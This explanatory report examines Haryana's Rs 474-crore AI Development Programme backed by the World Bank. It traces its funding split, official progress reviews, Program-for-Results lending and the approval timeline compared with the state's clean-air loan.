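# Haryana's Rs 474-crore AI Development Programme with the World Bank

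## What the programme is and where it came from

The Haryana AI Development Programme (HAIDP) is a plan by the government of Haryana, a state in northern India, to train people in artificial intelligence, support AI startups, build computing facilities and bring AI tools into government departments, with money and advice from the World Bank. The state cabinet approved an outlay of Rs 474.39 crore for it in May 2025, and Chief Minister Nayab Singh Saini reviewed its progress in April 2026. The cabinet approved it as the Haryana AI Development Project, and Saini calls it the Haryana AI Mission in his budget speeches. These names usually refer to the same plan, though "Mission" sometimes also covers AI work that the state began without waiting for the Bank's loan.

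### The state and the sum

Haryana borders Delhi on three sides. It has about 31 million people, based on the figures for output and output per head in *Haryana Budget Analysis 2026-27* (Dhariwal, 2026), compiled for PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that studies legislatures and budgets. Services make up 54% of the economy. Gurugram, on Delhi's southwestern edge, has a dense cluster of technology, consulting and outsourcing offices, many run by foreign companies, and the state wants more. In June 2026, according to Prokerala's *Niti Aayog* (2026), Saini asked the national government for an AI centre of excellence and a special package to develop hubs for AI and for "global capability centres", the in-house technology and back-office units that multinationals run in India. Haryana's ties to the capital are still growing. Lok Bhavan Haryana, the governor's office, reported approval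 for an extension of the Delhi Metro's Red Line to Kundli, on the Haryana side of the border.

Indian budgets count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million) and place commas to match, so Rs 2,23,658 crore is 223,658 crore, or about Rs 2.24 trillion. Rs 474 crore is Rs 4.74 billion. CSIS's *Haryana presents the State Budget, 2025-26 with an outlay of $23.87 billion* (2025), posted by the Washington think tank on 26 March 2025, implies a rate of about Rs 86 to the dollar, which puts the programme at roughly $55 million. A year later the rupee had fallen to about 90 to the dollar, judging by the rupee and dollar figures for another World Bank loan to Haryana, and the same outlay came to about $53 million.

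Saini is also the state's finance minister, and the budget documents print his name as Nayab Singh. Singh (2026), in *Budget 2026-27 Speech*, put the year's total budget at Rs 2,23,658.17 crore. The programme's whole outlay is 0.21% of that. Even this makes the programme look bigger than it is, because the cabinet meant the money to last three years: about Rs 158 crore a year, or 0.07% of one year's budget. (The budget total includes some Rs 36,000 crore of debt repayment. Leave all debt repayment out, as Dhariwal does, and the whole outlay rises to 0.25%.)

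Haryana could probably find Rs 158 crore a year without a foreign lender, even though salaries, pensions and interest take up 56% of its expected revenue. The case for borrowing from the World Bank therefore depends partly on what the Bank offers besides money.

### What the World Bank does for an Indian state

The World Bank makes long-term, low-interest loans to governments, and these come with advice and the Bank's own rules. Haryana already has such a loan, for $300 million to reduce air pollution in the state. The World Bank (2026) announced the signed agreement on 13 March 2026. The loan is repayable over 23.5 years, with no principal due for the first six. Saini put the interest rate at 2 percent.

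The World Bank can also help a borrower prepare its project, as it did in neighbouring Delhi. The Pioneer's *World Bank formally hands over project grant to Delhi for Rs 8,300* (2026) describes a clean-air programme in which a Bank loan covers 65% of the cost. Before disbursing any of the loan, the Bank gave Delhi a grant to prepare the project, and its staff took city officials through procurement, financial management, and environmental and social safeguards. For a plan as small as Haryana's AI programme, this help may matter more than the loan.

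Haryana cannot borrow from the World Bank directly. Article 293 of India's Constitution allows a state to borrow only within the country, and the Bank's Articles of Agreement require a member government to guarantee any loan for which it is not the borrower. So the national government borrows from the Bank and passes the money to the state. The clean-air agreement therefore needed three signatures. Juhi Mukherjee of the Department of Economic Affairs, part of the national finance ministry, signed for India. J. Ganesan signed for Haryana as head of the ARJUN Council, the not-for-profit company through which the state runs its Bank-backed projects, and Paul Procee signed for the Bank. The AI programme must follow the same process, so its outline proposal went to national ministries first.

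### From a meeting to two budget speeches

The idea first became public after a meeting in Chandigarh, the state capital, on Friday 29 November 2024. The Pioneer's *Global Artificial Intelligence Centre to be set up in Hry with support* (2024) reports that Saini told journalists Haryana would set up a Global AI Centre with the Bank's help. He linked it to a manifesto promise to make the state a "global education hub" where young people would learn AI and other modern skills. Auguste Koume, then the Bank's country director for India, praised Haryana's closeness to Delhi as a draw for foreign investors. The Tribune's *Global AI centre to come up in Haryana with World Bank support* adds that the state's industries and environment minister, Rao Narbir Singh, attended. The two reports share so many sentences that they probably come from the same government handout, so they count as one source.

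Neither report gives a cost, site or date for the centre. In November 2024 it was still an idea that both sides liked, much less developed than the clean-air project discussed at the same meeting. That project already had a full budget of Rs 3,647 crore, made up of a Rs 2,498 crore Bank loan, Rs 1,066 crore of state money and a Rs 83 crore grant. By March 2026 Saini was giving the loan as Rs 2,672 crore and the grant as Rs 44 crore.

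Less than four months later, on 17 March 2025, Singh (2025) proposed a Haryana AI Mission in *Budget 2025-26 Speech*. He argued that after ten years of putting services online, departments held a great deal of data on citizens' dealings with the state, and could use it to make policy and automate administration. The Mission would open a hub in Gurugram and another in Panchkula, next to Chandigarh, and the hubs would train over 50,000 young people and professionals. He told the assembly that the World Bank had given "an initial assurance of Rs 474 crore in support".

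The World Bank's assurance is a weaker commitment than a budget allocation, and Saini named no state money for the AI Mission. In the same list of proposals, he asked for an initial Rs 10 crore for an anti-drugs authority and Rs 5 crore for a long-term planning task force.

His wording also left it unclear who would pay, because "Rs 474 crore in support" sounds like the Bank's own contribution. According to The Week's *Haryana cabinet approves Rs 474 cr AI Development project* (2025), the cabinet seven weeks later treated Rs 474.39 crore as the total cost and expected the Bank to cover 70% of it, which would be about Rs 332 crore. Aparajita, the director of the state's information technology department, still described roughly Rs 470–474 crore of "assistance from the World Bank" in an article for the trade magazine Elets eGov.

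Saini returned to the plan in his next budget speech, on 2 March 2026. Singh told the assembly that the Bank would approve two more projects by October 2026: a water project "amounting to" Rs 5,715 crore and the AI Mission, "amounting to" Rs 474 crore. In June, Saini announced that the Bank had approved a loan of Rs 4,000 crore for the water project, the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026) reported. The loan is 70% of Rs 5,715 crore, so the larger figure must have been the cost of the whole project. The Rs 474 crore could likewise be the full cost of the AI Mission.

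Saini told the assembly that he expected the Bank's approval by a certain month, but news reports of the 2026 budget presented the expected funding as a budget allocation. The Tribune's *Rs 474-cr AI Mission to future-proof Haryana workforce* describes a "dedicated allocation" of Rs 474 crore, and the state broadcaster's News On AIR (2026) reports that Saini proposed to allocate that sum. Anyone who relied on these reports would think Haryana had set the money aside in March 2026.

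The training target doubled between the two speeches, from over 50,000 people to one lakh, while the outlay stayed the same. If the entire outlay went to training, it would provide Rs 94,800 per person under the first target and Rs 47,400, or a little over $500, under the second. The real figure must be lower, since the same money also has to pay for computing and startups. The state may now be planning shorter or cheaper courses, or it may have chosen one lakh because it is a rounder number. Saini did not explain the change when he announced it. Aparajita, writing in 2026, still used the old target of 50,000.

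The programme has moved more slowly than the March speech implied. In August 2026, Saini was urging the Bank to speed up the launch, according to The Pioneer's *CM Saini discusses AI, data-driven governance with World Bank team* (2026). On 6 December, Punjab Kesari's *अब 'अर्जुन' के निशाने पर प्रदूषण और तकनीक* (2026) still described the AI plan as a future project, which the state would now carry out through ARJUN, together with the clean-air project.

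### The IndiaAI Mission and the five pillars

Haryana modelled the programme on the national IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024 with Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, about 22 times the Haryana outlay. A division of the national electronics and IT ministry runs the mission. *Transforming India with AI* (2025), from the government's press office, PIB, lists the mission's seven parts: computing power, applications, a platform for datasets, Indian-built foundation models (the large general models that underlie other AI products), skills, startup finance, and "safe and trusted AI".

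The national programme has made the most progress on computing. It set out to provide 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and by October 2025 it had 38,000, which users could rent at a subsidised Rs 65 an hour. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 20,000 more, according to PIB's *भारत का एआई गौरव* (2026). This makes it harder to attract users to the state computing facility that Haryana plans in Panchkula, because a startup in Gurugram that can rent national GPUs at that price needs a good reason to use the state's.

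Other national schemes overlap with the programme, so a building or a trainee could easily be counted twice. In January 2026 the ministry raised Haryana's share of IndiaAI data labs, which teach basic data and AI skills in public training institutes and polytechnics, from six institutions to 23. According to Aparajita's account in Elets eGov, the state was slow to name the 17 additional institutions because a post in the responsible office was vacant. The ministry is also backing AI centres of excellence at Rs 20 crore each. Haryana has picked Gurugram and Panchkula for them, the same two cities that Saini chose for the programme's hubs.

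The programme itself has five pillars, which Rediff's *Haryana's AI Programme Gains Momentum with World Bank Collaboration* (2026) lists from an official statement of April 2026. The list is the national one with computing and datasets merged and foundation models left out. The cabinet's 2025 description and Saini's later remarks give a fair idea of what each pillar would buy:

- Skilling and workforce development would pay for AI training for more than one lakh residents, some of it at a proposed "AI Gurukul", named after the traditional Indian residential school.
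- Startup financing and incubation would give more than 100 young companies mentoring and access to shared computers.
- Compute and datasets would pay for the Haryana Advanced Computing Facility in Panchkula, and perhaps for the "data lake", a common store of departments' records, that Saini wants.
- Use cases and applications would put AI tools into departments such as agriculture, health and education, after trials in the AI Sandbox, the state's controlled setting for testing them on government problems.
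- Ethical AI governance would presumably pay for audits and bias tests of those tools, since the national pillar it copies funds projects of that kind.

The Global AI Centre of November 2024 has no pillar of its own. The cabinet placed it in Gurugram, and Aparajita described it as an anchor for research and work with industry, so its costs could fall under several headings. Foundation models may also return, because in August 2026 Saini suggested to the Bank that Haryana should have its own AI model that covers the state's laws and procedures and helps officials decide cases faster.

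Ethical governance is the newest of the programme's five pillars. The Week's report of the cabinet decision in May 2025 lists the two centres, training, AI in public administration, help for startups and partnerships with private firms, but does not mention ethics. By April 2026 ethical governance was one of the five pillars. It is also the only one for which the April statement and the budget speeches give no facility or numerical target.

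## Official statements: what the Chief Minister's reviews reported

Most public information about the programme's progress comes from the state government. After meetings, it issues statements that the national news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) and local papers publish with light edits. Daily Excelsior's *Haryana CM reviews progress of Rs 474-cr AI development programme* and Rediff carry the same PTI account of the April review almost word for word, so they count as one source.

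These statements are good evidence of when Saini met whom, what he intended at the time and what sum officials had in mind, but poor evidence that anything has worked. Officials have an obvious reason to stress what is going well in their own work, and the accounts of the April, June and August meetings include no figures for people trained or startups incubated so far. The statements are more useful when compared with each other, because the government has described the same plan differently from month to month.

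### The April review

Saini held the review in Chandigarh on 8 April 2026, after a World Bank team had spent the previous two days in Panchkula. On 6 April, departments were given 15 days, until about 21 April, to identify problems that AI might help with. The state would then choose priorities for the AI Sandbox from their answers. On 7 April, the Bank's team met private firms to discuss training, startup incubation and "compute procurement models", or ways a government can obtain computing power.

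That last topic suggests that, eleven months after the cabinet approved a computing facility, officials were still deciding whether to buy machines, rent them or combine the two. The choice matters because the programme lasts three years. AI chips are expensive and become outdated quickly, so if the state bought them in the final year, it would pay full price for equipment the programme itself would barely use. Renting would avoid this but leave the state with no equipment when the funding ends.

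The request to departments also came late. The cabinet had already fixed the outlay, so the figure can't have come from a costed list of their needs. Departments could name familiar problems in 15 days, but they probably couldn't check whether their records were good enough for an AI tool to use. The exercise still seems to have helped the state choose problems to work on. By 1 June it had picked five, including sorting citizens' complaints and spotting damaged roads, according to ThePrint's *What is the Haryana AI Sandbox* (2026).

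The April statement gives two targets, over one lakh residents trained in AI and more than 100 startups incubated, but doesn't define "trained" or "incubated". A trained resident could have finished a six-month course or attended an afternoon webinar, and an incubated startup could have had a year of mentoring or just a login to a shared computer. The only deadline is the end of the 2025–2028 period that the cabinet set for the whole programme. If training began in January 2027 and ended in May 2028, three years after the cabinet's decision, the state would have to train about 6,000 people a month, so it may well ask for more time.

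The statement repeats the cabinet's 70:30 split between the Bank and the state, which would leave Haryana to find about Rs 142 crore. It describes the sandbox separately, as "fully funded by the World Bank". J. Ganesan, the head of ARJUN, told ThePrint that the Bank offered the sandbox to Haryana while the state was working on its clean-air and AI projects. This would explain how the state could open the sandbox in June, while it was still waiting for the programme's loan. It also means progress on the sandbox is weak evidence of progress on the rest of the programme.

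According to PTI, officials told Saini, among other things, that the national finance ministry had approved the outline proposal in January and that they expected to submit the detailed plan in June. PTI's account attributes no remark to Saini.

### The June review

Saini was the main speaker at the next review, on Saturday 20 June, which covered both the clean-air project and the AI programme. 5 Dariya News' *Haryana to Launch AI Sandbox* (2026) reports more plans than the April statement did, and many of them concern the government's own data.

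Haryana would set up a State AI Data Centre in Panchkula to collect data and match it through the Parivar Pehchan Patra (family ID), the household database the state uses to decide who receives benefits. Saini also promised a State Data Lake and a Haryana Data Exchange, with a policy to govern the exchange. In a data exchange, each department usually keeps its own records and releases particular ones when another department asks. A data lake usually copies records from many departments into one store, which makes analysis easier but puts a great deal of personal information in one place. A state can have both, but it then needs to decide which records go where, and the June account doesn't cover this.

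The data centre is probably the same project as the Haryana Advanced Computing Facility. Both are in Panchkula, and official statements pair each of them with the Global AI Centre in Gurugram. If they are the same project, its purpose has widened. Startups training or running models mainly need GPUs, while a department matching household records needs storage, backups and strict access controls. One building can serve both groups, but the state would have to prevent the startups from accessing the household records, and the two groups would compete for the same budget.

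In the June account, Saini named the Panchkula and Gurugram facilities and said that "these projects" would involve an investment of Rs 474 crore. That is the approved outlay for the entire programme, including training and startups, so it is not a reliable figure for the cost of any building. Whoever wrote the press note probably attached the programme's total to its two most visible parts.

Saini also announced the AI Gurukul. In June he presented it as a scheme to teach AI to children and said its students would be able to "secure placements within a year with ease". Since he was talking about job placements, "children" may only be a loose translation from Hindi. Indian officials often use the word for students of any age. In August he described the Gurukul as a way to prepare "youth" for future jobs. Neither account gives a site, syllabus, number of places or start date. The promise about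 placements is the closest these statements come to predicting a result for trainees, and Saini cited no earlier group of students to support it.

The Chief Minister promised a review every three months to keep both projects on time. After the 20 June review, the next was due around 20 September, but there seems to be no published account of it, though the state may have held it privately. Regular reviews could still help officials catch delays, but the public learns little from them unless the state publishes figures each time. The only AI figures in the report of the June review are for planned spending.

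### The August meeting with the World Bank

Saini met a World Bank delegation in Chandigarh on Wednesday, 5 August. Rediff's *Haryana CM Discusses AI, Digital Governance With World Bank* (2026) attributes its account to an official release, and The Pioneer published nearly the same text.

In August, Saini asked the Bank to speed up the launch, although less than seven weeks earlier the account of the June review had described the clean-air and AI projects as already "launched in the state". The August version is easier to believe, because a chief minister has no reason to ask a lender to hurry a project that is already running. It is also the only one of these statements that comes close to admitting a delay. The request implies that the Bank was delaying the project, but the state may have been just as responsible, since the Bank can't finish its appraisal until it has the detailed plan.

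The Bank's officials planned to show the sandbox to IT ministers and specialists at the Korea Digital Summit from 19 to 22 October, and they invited Saini to attend. The Pioneer reports that they would present the sandbox's "achievements", but it was only two months old in August and could not have had many by then. The Bank is also paying for the sandbox and helped to build it, so the invitation shows the Bank's interest but is not an independent assessment.

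At the meeting, Saini proposed adding skill centres in every district to the plan, with training that matches industry demand. He also proposed an AI model to help officials apply the state's laws and procedures.

A "dedicated AI model" could mean several things, at very different costs. Haryana could train a large language model from scratch, which would be very expensive and probably pointless, since existing models already read and write Hindi and English well. It could train an existing model further on government documents. Or it could connect an existing model, unchanged, to a searchable library of the state's laws and orders. An official would type a question, the software would find the relevant passages, and the model would write an answer based on them, with references the official could check.

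A searchable library would suit Saini's purpose best. Governments change their rules often, and staff can replace an outdated order in a library on the day it lapses, while a model trained on the old rule may keep repeating it. Officials also need references, because a quick answer about someone's pension is of little use if they can't see which rule it is based on. Someone would have to gather every department's orders, decide which are still in force and keep the collection up to date. Saini named no budget, developer or date for the model, so in August it was a suggestion to the Bank and not yet part of the programme.

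### Two centres, or four

The official accounts agree that Haryana wants AI facilities in Panchkula and Gurugram. They don't agree on how many.

The cabinet placed the Haryana Advanced Computing Facility and the Global AI Centre in the World Bank-backed programme, but the April 2026 statement describes them as hubs "under the IndiaAI Mission". It names the partner in Panchkula as Software Technology Parks of India (STPI), a national government body that supports software exporters, and the partner in Gurugram as NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

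The Mainstream's *Haryana to establish 2 AI centres of excellence in Panchkula and Gurugram* describes two "centres of excellence" in the same cities and with the same two partners as the facilities in the April statement, at a total cost of Rs 40 crore (about $4.4 million). The Gurugram centre would build on an existing technology hub and work on healthcare, agriculture, education, the environment and public services. The state would develop the Panchkula centre from scratch, for governance, financial inclusion, disaster management and citizen services. These centres seem to be separate from the April facilities. In June, Saini listed the data centre and the Global AI Centre, then mentioned the two centres of excellence as "besides this". Aparajita, the state's IT director, also writes about them separately in her article for Elets eGov.

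According to Aparajita, only Rs 7 crore of each centre's Rs 20 crore is for buildings and equipment, and the other Rs 13 crore covers four years of running costs. Rs 7 crore is enough to fit out offices and a modest laboratory, but not to build an advanced computing facility, so the Rs 40 crore for the two centres cannot be the whole cost of what the cabinet approved. The most likely arrangement is that the national scheme pays mainly for staff and activities at both sites, and the Bank-backed programme pays for the larger equipment.

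The Mainstream gives the funding split for the centres of excellence as 40:40:20 among the national government, the state and industry partners, which works out at Rs 16 crore, Rs 16 crore and Rs 8 crore. The Mainstream mostly repackages news from elsewhere, but better sources support the split. Aparajita gives the same one and describes it as the national IT ministry's standard formula. Indian Infrastructure's *Karnataka approves setting up of Rs 200 million AI CoE at Bengaluru* (2026) reports a centre in Bengaluru, Karnataka, with the same split and the same Rs 20 crore cost, again with NASSCOM as a partner.

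Haryana's two centres are therefore a small part of a national scheme with Rs 1,160 crore for 58 centres. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told parliament on 29 July that the national government had approved all 58, as *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports. The 58 presumably include Haryana's two.

The industry share may also include public money, because The Mainstream counts STPI, which belongs to the national IT ministry, among the industry partners. If STPI pays part of the Rs 8 crore, the public share of the two centres' funding will be above 80%. A company that puts its own money into a centre has more reason than a government body to make sure the centre's courses and tools are useful.

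The accounts also differ on who will build the centres. The Mainstream names ARJUN, and Aparajita names Hartron, the state's electronics corporation. The difference may matter little in practice, because Ganesan runs both.

There is little sign of construction. In late May 2026 the state approved a new policy for IT and AI. CSIS's *States Weekly Newsletter* (2026) reports that under this policy Haryana "plans to establish" the Gurugram centre and the Panchkula computing facility. By 20 June, Saini was saying that the state was establishing both. Neither account mentions a contract, a construction start or an opening date, so the change in wording is weak evidence that anything happened in between. Gurugram will probably open first, since it already has a hub to build on.

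### How the account changed

| Date and occasion | Training target | State of the programme | ARJUN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, cabinet decision | Over 50,000 professionals | Approved for 2025–2028 | Cabinet approves a company for externally aided projects | The Week and Rediff's *Haryana Approves Rs 474 Crore AI Development Project* |
| March 2026, budget and clean-air loan | One lakh young people | Hubs under development | Its chief executive signs the clean-air agreement | The Tribune and World Bank |
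| 8 April 2026, review | Over one lakh residents | "Being developed jointly with the World Bank" | No mention | Rediff |
| 20 June 2026, review | None given | "Launched in the state" | "Would be constituted" | 5 Dariya News |
| 5 August 2026, meeting with the Bank | None given | Saini asks the Bank to speed up the launch | No mention | The Pioneer |
| 6 December 2026, press report | One lakh young people | Still to be carried out | Will carry out both projects | Punjab Kesari |

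The description of the trainees changed when Saini doubled the training target in March 2026. The 2025 plan was mainly for people with careers. PRS Legislative Research summarised that year's budget as providing training for over 50,000 "professionals", and the cabinet decision used the term "workforce transition", which usually means helping workers whose jobs are changing. In March 2026 The Tribune reported that one lakh "young people" would be trained in advanced AI skills for well-paid jobs, and in April the trainees were described as "residents".

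This may explain part of the doubling. Retraining a working accountant or programmer takes time and good teachers. A target that counts any resident is much easier to reach, because a school pupil who completes a short online course can count towards it. The April wording would allow this, but the state may not intend it, and the budget's mention of advanced skills suggests that it doesn't.

Official statements still differed on who pays after the cabinet decision. Yugmarg's *Haryana to emerge as new hub for startups* reports that in a speech in early 2026, Saini again attributed nearly the whole outlay, Rs 470 crore, to the World Bank. The April statement returned to the 70:30 split. The cabinet's version is safer to use because it comes from a formal decision, while the speech was promotional.

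Saini inaugurated the AI sandbox on 1 June at the Taj hotel in Gurugram, where Ganesan demonstrated it. But on 20 June he announced that Haryana "would launch an AI Sandbox", and 5 Dariya News put this in its headline. An official may have drafted the 20 June statement from an old briefing note, or Saini may have meant the start of practical work with startups. At the inauguration the state gave startups a set of problems to solve. Elets eGov reports that the state planned to name the successful ones at an AI summit in the third week of June, and only then to sign agreements with them and give them access to data. If Saini meant this later work, "would launch" was fair, but the 1 June event had only opened a competition, and testing had not begun.

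Official statements also conflict on when ARJUN was set up. The cabinet approved the creation of a company for externally aided projects in May 2025. Ganesan signed the clean-air agreement as ARJUN's chief executive in March 2026. In early June he told ThePrint that the government had launched ARJUN the year before, that Saini was its chairman and that it was already carrying out the clean-air project. But at the June review that followed, which Ganesan attended, Saini said that the company "would be constituted". The same account also says that the company's set-up would be expanded, which only makes sense if it already existed. Saini may have been referring to a later step, such as filling posts or setting up a unit for the AI programme. Either way, the June headline that ARJUN was "to be constituted" is wrong about when the company began.

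Punjab Kesari's 6 December report on ARJUN's role in the two projects contains less news than it seems to. According to Ganesan, ARJUN was already carrying out the clean-air project in June. The report confirms that ARJUN is in charge of the AI programme, but the cabinet had chosen this arrangement 19 months earlier, when it approved the programme and the company at the same meeting.

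## Approval and lending records: what has been financed so far

By early December 2026, Haryana's cabinet had approved the programme and the national finance ministry had approved the outline proposal, but there was no public sign that the World Bank had agreed to a loan. The Bank is paying for the AI Sandbox separately. The rest of the Rs 474 crore is still only planned spending, most of it from money Haryana has yet to borrow.

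### The cabinet decision and the 70:30 split

The cabinet approved the programme on 5 May 2025. The Week reports a 70:30 split, which makes the Bank's share Rs 332.07 crore and Haryana's Rs 142.32 crore. The Bank's share is about $37 million to $39 million, depending on the exchange rate, or roughly an eighth of its clean-air loan to the state.

The financing split probably has little to do with the AI plan's needs, because Haryana's other World Bank projects have nearly the same one. The Bank's loan covers 70% of the water project's cost. For the clean-air project, the share is 68.5%, based on figures from an official spokesperson in The Tribune's *World Bank approves USD 305 million for Haryana’s clean air project*.

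Reports that credit the Bank with the whole Rs 474 crore come from Saini's first budget speech, which he gave before the cabinet settled the split. The Week's *Haryana budget proposes Rs 5,000 cr for Lado Lakshmi Yojana* (2025) quoted him as saying that the Bank had assured "assistance of Rs 474 crore". This was the only figure reporters had at the time, but anyone repeating it after May 2025 overstates the Bank's share by about Rs 142 crore.

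The 70% figure is correct, but official accounts can mislead by describing the Bank as "contributing" that share, because Haryana has to repay a loan. Unless the Bank adds a grant, the state's taxpayers will eventually cover the full cost, plus interest.

The Bank's share in rupees may also change before the loan is signed. As the rupee fell, officials raised their rupee figure for the $300 million clean-air loan by about 7%. ETV Bharat reports a higher figure from the 2026 budget speech, Rs 2,716 crore of "financial assistance", because that total includes a grant. If the Bank also sets the AI loan in dollars, a weaker rupee would give Haryana more rupees to spend at first and more to repay later.

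Haryana's own share is harder to trace. Saini named no state money for the AI Mission when he proposed it. The same speech, *Budget 2025-26* (Singh, 2025), set aside Rs 138 crore for the first year of a Japan-supported horticulture project costing Rs 2,738 crore over nine years, so the Bank's involvement doesn't explain why the AI Mission had no budget provision. The plan was probably too new to have one, since the cabinet had not yet approved it.

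In Elets eGov, Aparajita lists other funding around the programme, including a Rs 20 crore state research fund and a Rs 2,000 crore "Fund of Funds", which would invest in startups through other funds. She calls these state-level measures, but Saini told the assembly in 2025 that the state would encourage private investors to put up the Rs 2,000 crore. That sum, more than four times the programme's outlay, is a target for private investment and shouldn't count as finance for the programme.

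### How Program-for-Results pays

The cabinet planned to borrow through Program-for-Results, a form of World Bank lending that pays out when agreed results are verified. Hornbill TV, a broadcaster in north-eastern India, carried a news agency's account of the decision with more financial detail than most. In an ordinary project loan, the Bank pays for particular things, such as a contractor's bill or a batch of computers. Under Program-for-Results, it pays for outcomes or milestones, and the borrower can reach them in its own way. The process has four main steps:

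1. Haryana and the Bank agree on a list of disbursement-linked indicators, which are measurable results that each release a set part of the loan. They also agree on what will count as proof.
2. The state runs the programme and pays for it from its own budget.
3. When the state reports a result, an independent agency checks it. The agency might inspect a building, compare attendance registers with identity records or telephone a sample of trainees.
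4. The Bank pays the amount attached to the result that the agency has confirmed. If the state has reached only part of a target, it may receive part of the money, depending on the agreement.

Haryana would therefore have to spend first and borrow afterwards. It can probably manage this, since the whole programme would cost about Rs 158 crore a year. The Bank's general rules also allow an advance of up to about a quarter of such a loan, here roughly Rs 83 crore.

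The choice of indicators matters more than the method of payment. As an invented example, suppose the Bank attaches Rs 60 crore to AI training and the state enrols one lakh people, of whom 55,000 finish and 8,000 have a job that uses the training six months later. The Bank could pay for everyone who enrolled, or only for the 8,000 with such a job.

| Invented indicator | People enrolled | People employed after six months |
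|---|---|---|
| Payment per person | Rs 6,000 | Rs 30,000 |
| Target | 1,00,000 people | 20,000 people |
| Most the Bank would pay | Rs 60 crore | Rs 60 crore |
| Result the agency confirms | 1,00,000 people | 8,000 people |
| What the Bank pays | Rs 60 crore | Rs 24 crore |

The same training brings in Rs 60 crore under one indicator and Rs 24 crore under the other. If the Bank paid for enrolment, the state could earn the full amount with short, cheap courses that nobody finishes. If it paid for employment, the state would have a reason to find out what employers want, but also to pick trainees who would have found work anyway. The agency would confirm that 8,000 people had jobs, but not how many got them because of the course. It would also need payroll records or interviews long after the classes ended, which would make its task harder. A reasonable compromise would be to pay part of the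 money when people pass an outside exam and the rest when they find work.

Missing a target would also cost Haryana less than the table suggests, because the state would lose Rs 36 crore of cheap credit but have Rs 36 crore less to repay. Saini put the interest on the clean-air loan at 2%. If the state pays about 7% on its own bonds, borrowing the Rs 36 crore that way would cost about Rs 1.8 crore a year in extra interest, or less if the rupee keeps falling. This is a small penalty for a government with an annual budget of over Rs 2 lakh crore. The embarrassment of missing a target might matter more, but only if the state publishes the target.

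Neither the state nor the Bank seems to have published the AI programme's indicators. Saini's two main targets, one lakh people trained and 100 startups incubated, could easily become indicators, and both measure participation. When the clean-air loan was signed, the World Bank (2026) gave targets for both participation and employment. About 2,000 small and medium-sized firms would receive incentives to adopt cleaner technology, and the programme would help 10,000 people get jobs on electric buses. The announcement didn't specify which targets would trigger payments, but the jobs figure suggests that the Bank would be open to an employment target for the AI programme too.

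The Bank could also choose a different form of lending when it appraises the AI programme. In May 2025, the cabinet planned to use Program-for-Results, and officials have said little about it in public since.

### The chain of approvals

The first approval came on 17 April 2025, when, according to Hornbill TV, a state finance committee chaired by Saini approved the not-for-profit company that would run the programme and that became ARJUN. On 5 May, the cabinet approved the company and the AI programme together. Saini also chaired the cabinet, so this second approval gave the plan little independent scrutiny.

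The outline proposal, or preliminary project report, then went to the national government. Rediff reports that the electronics and IT ministry and NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, cleared it first. The Department of Economic Affairs, which handles foreign borrowing, approved it in January 2026, about eight months after the cabinet decision.

The department's approval means that India is willing to seek a loan for the project, but it doesn't commit the Bank to lend. The Bank needs a much fuller plan before it can lend, and Haryana expected to submit its detailed project report in June 2026. Such a report normally covers costs, staffing, purchasing and a timetable. For a Program-for-Results loan, the state and the Bank also have to agree on the indicators and how an outside agency will check them.

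There seems to be no public account of Haryana submitting the detailed report, in June or later. Saini's request in August for a faster launch doesn't show whether the state had submitted it. States rarely announce that they have sent a document to a ministry, so Haryana may have submitted the report without saying so publicly.

The Bank's side of the process is usually easier to trace. The Bank assigns a project a number and publishes documents as it prepares the loan. Its board of executive directors then votes, and finally the borrower and the Bank sign. Public accounts of the AI programme mention none of these steps. Newspapers seldom report project numbers or early documents, so their absence from these accounts is weak evidence that they don't exist. The Bank's project database would be the place to check.

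The lack of any announcement of a board vote or a signature is much stronger evidence. The Bank issued a press release for each of these steps in the clean-air project, and Saini announced the water loan in June. He would have had good reason to announce the AI loan too, because he had told the assembly to expect both loans by October 2026.

The Bank approved the water loan well before October, so a general slowdown in its lending to Haryana probably doesn't explain the delay. The AI loan's small size may be a better explanation. Bank staff have to assess a borrower's finances, purchasing rules and safeguards whether it wants $37 million or $300 million, so a small loan takes a lot of work for the amount lent. Officials also have far less experience estimating the cost of AI training and computing than the cost of a canal or a bus fleet.

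### How long the clean-air project took

The clean-air project is the best available guide to how long the remaining steps could take, because it has the same state government, lender and company in charge. The Bank first disclosed it on 14 February 2024, under the number P502491. The date comes from *Haryana Clean Air Program for Sustainable Development*, an entry in the Early Warning System, a database that helps communities follow projects financed by development banks.

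The state finished much of the preparation before taking the project to the cabinet. On 26 November 2024, a committee led by Vivek Joshi, the state's top civil servant, approved a draft of the detailed project report, according to Lokmat Times' *DPR for Haryana clean air project for sustainable development approved* (2024). On 4 December, the World Bank disclosed the *Environmental and Social Commitment Plan (ESCP)* (2024), in which the borrower commits to managing the project's risks to people and the environment. The cabinet approved the project on 23 January 2025, according to The Tribune's *Cabinet nod to project to make state pollution-free by 2030*.

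Even with this preparation, the Bank took another ten and a half months to approve the loan. The Early Warning System entry lists the board's vote for 17 July 2025, but the World Bank's *India* (2025) dates the approval to 10 December, almost five months later. The parties signed the agreement three months after that.

| Step | Clean-air project | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| First Bank document | February 2024 | None reported |
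| Detailed project report | State committee approves a draft, November 2024 | Expected June 2026, no submission reported |
| State cabinet approval | 23 January 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| Bank board approval | 10 December 2025 | None reported; Saini expected it by October 2026 |
| Signed loan | 13 March 2026 | None reported |

The cabinet approved the clean-air project at a much later stage of preparation than the AI programme. The state already had a draft of the clean-air project's detailed report, and the Bank had been publishing documents for almost a year. When the cabinet approved the AI programme, the national government hadn't yet cleared even the outline. Counting from the cabinet decision would therefore give too early a date for the AI loan, so it is better to count from the detailed report.

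For the clean air project, the state and the Bank took fifteen and a half months to go from approval of the draft report to a signed loan. If Haryana finished the AI report on time, at the end of June 2026, the same pace would put the signing in mid-October 2027. That would leave about seven months before May 2028, three years after the cabinet's decision. If the state finishes the report at the end of December 2026, the signing would move to mid-April 2028, leaving about one month.

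The AI loan could move faster because it is far smaller and ARJUN's staff have already taken one loan through the process. If the Bank's board approved it in January 2027 and the parties signed three months later, as they did for the clean air loan, the state would have about 13 months. That might be enough time to run many short courses, but it would be tight for building a computing facility and showing that people use it, especially as an outside agency would have to check the results before the Bank paid.

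The clean-air project could absorb its delays more easily because the cabinet had approved it for six financial years, from 2024-25 to 2029-30, and four remained when the parties signed the loan. The AI programme has only three years, and by early December 2026, 19 months had passed without a reported loan.

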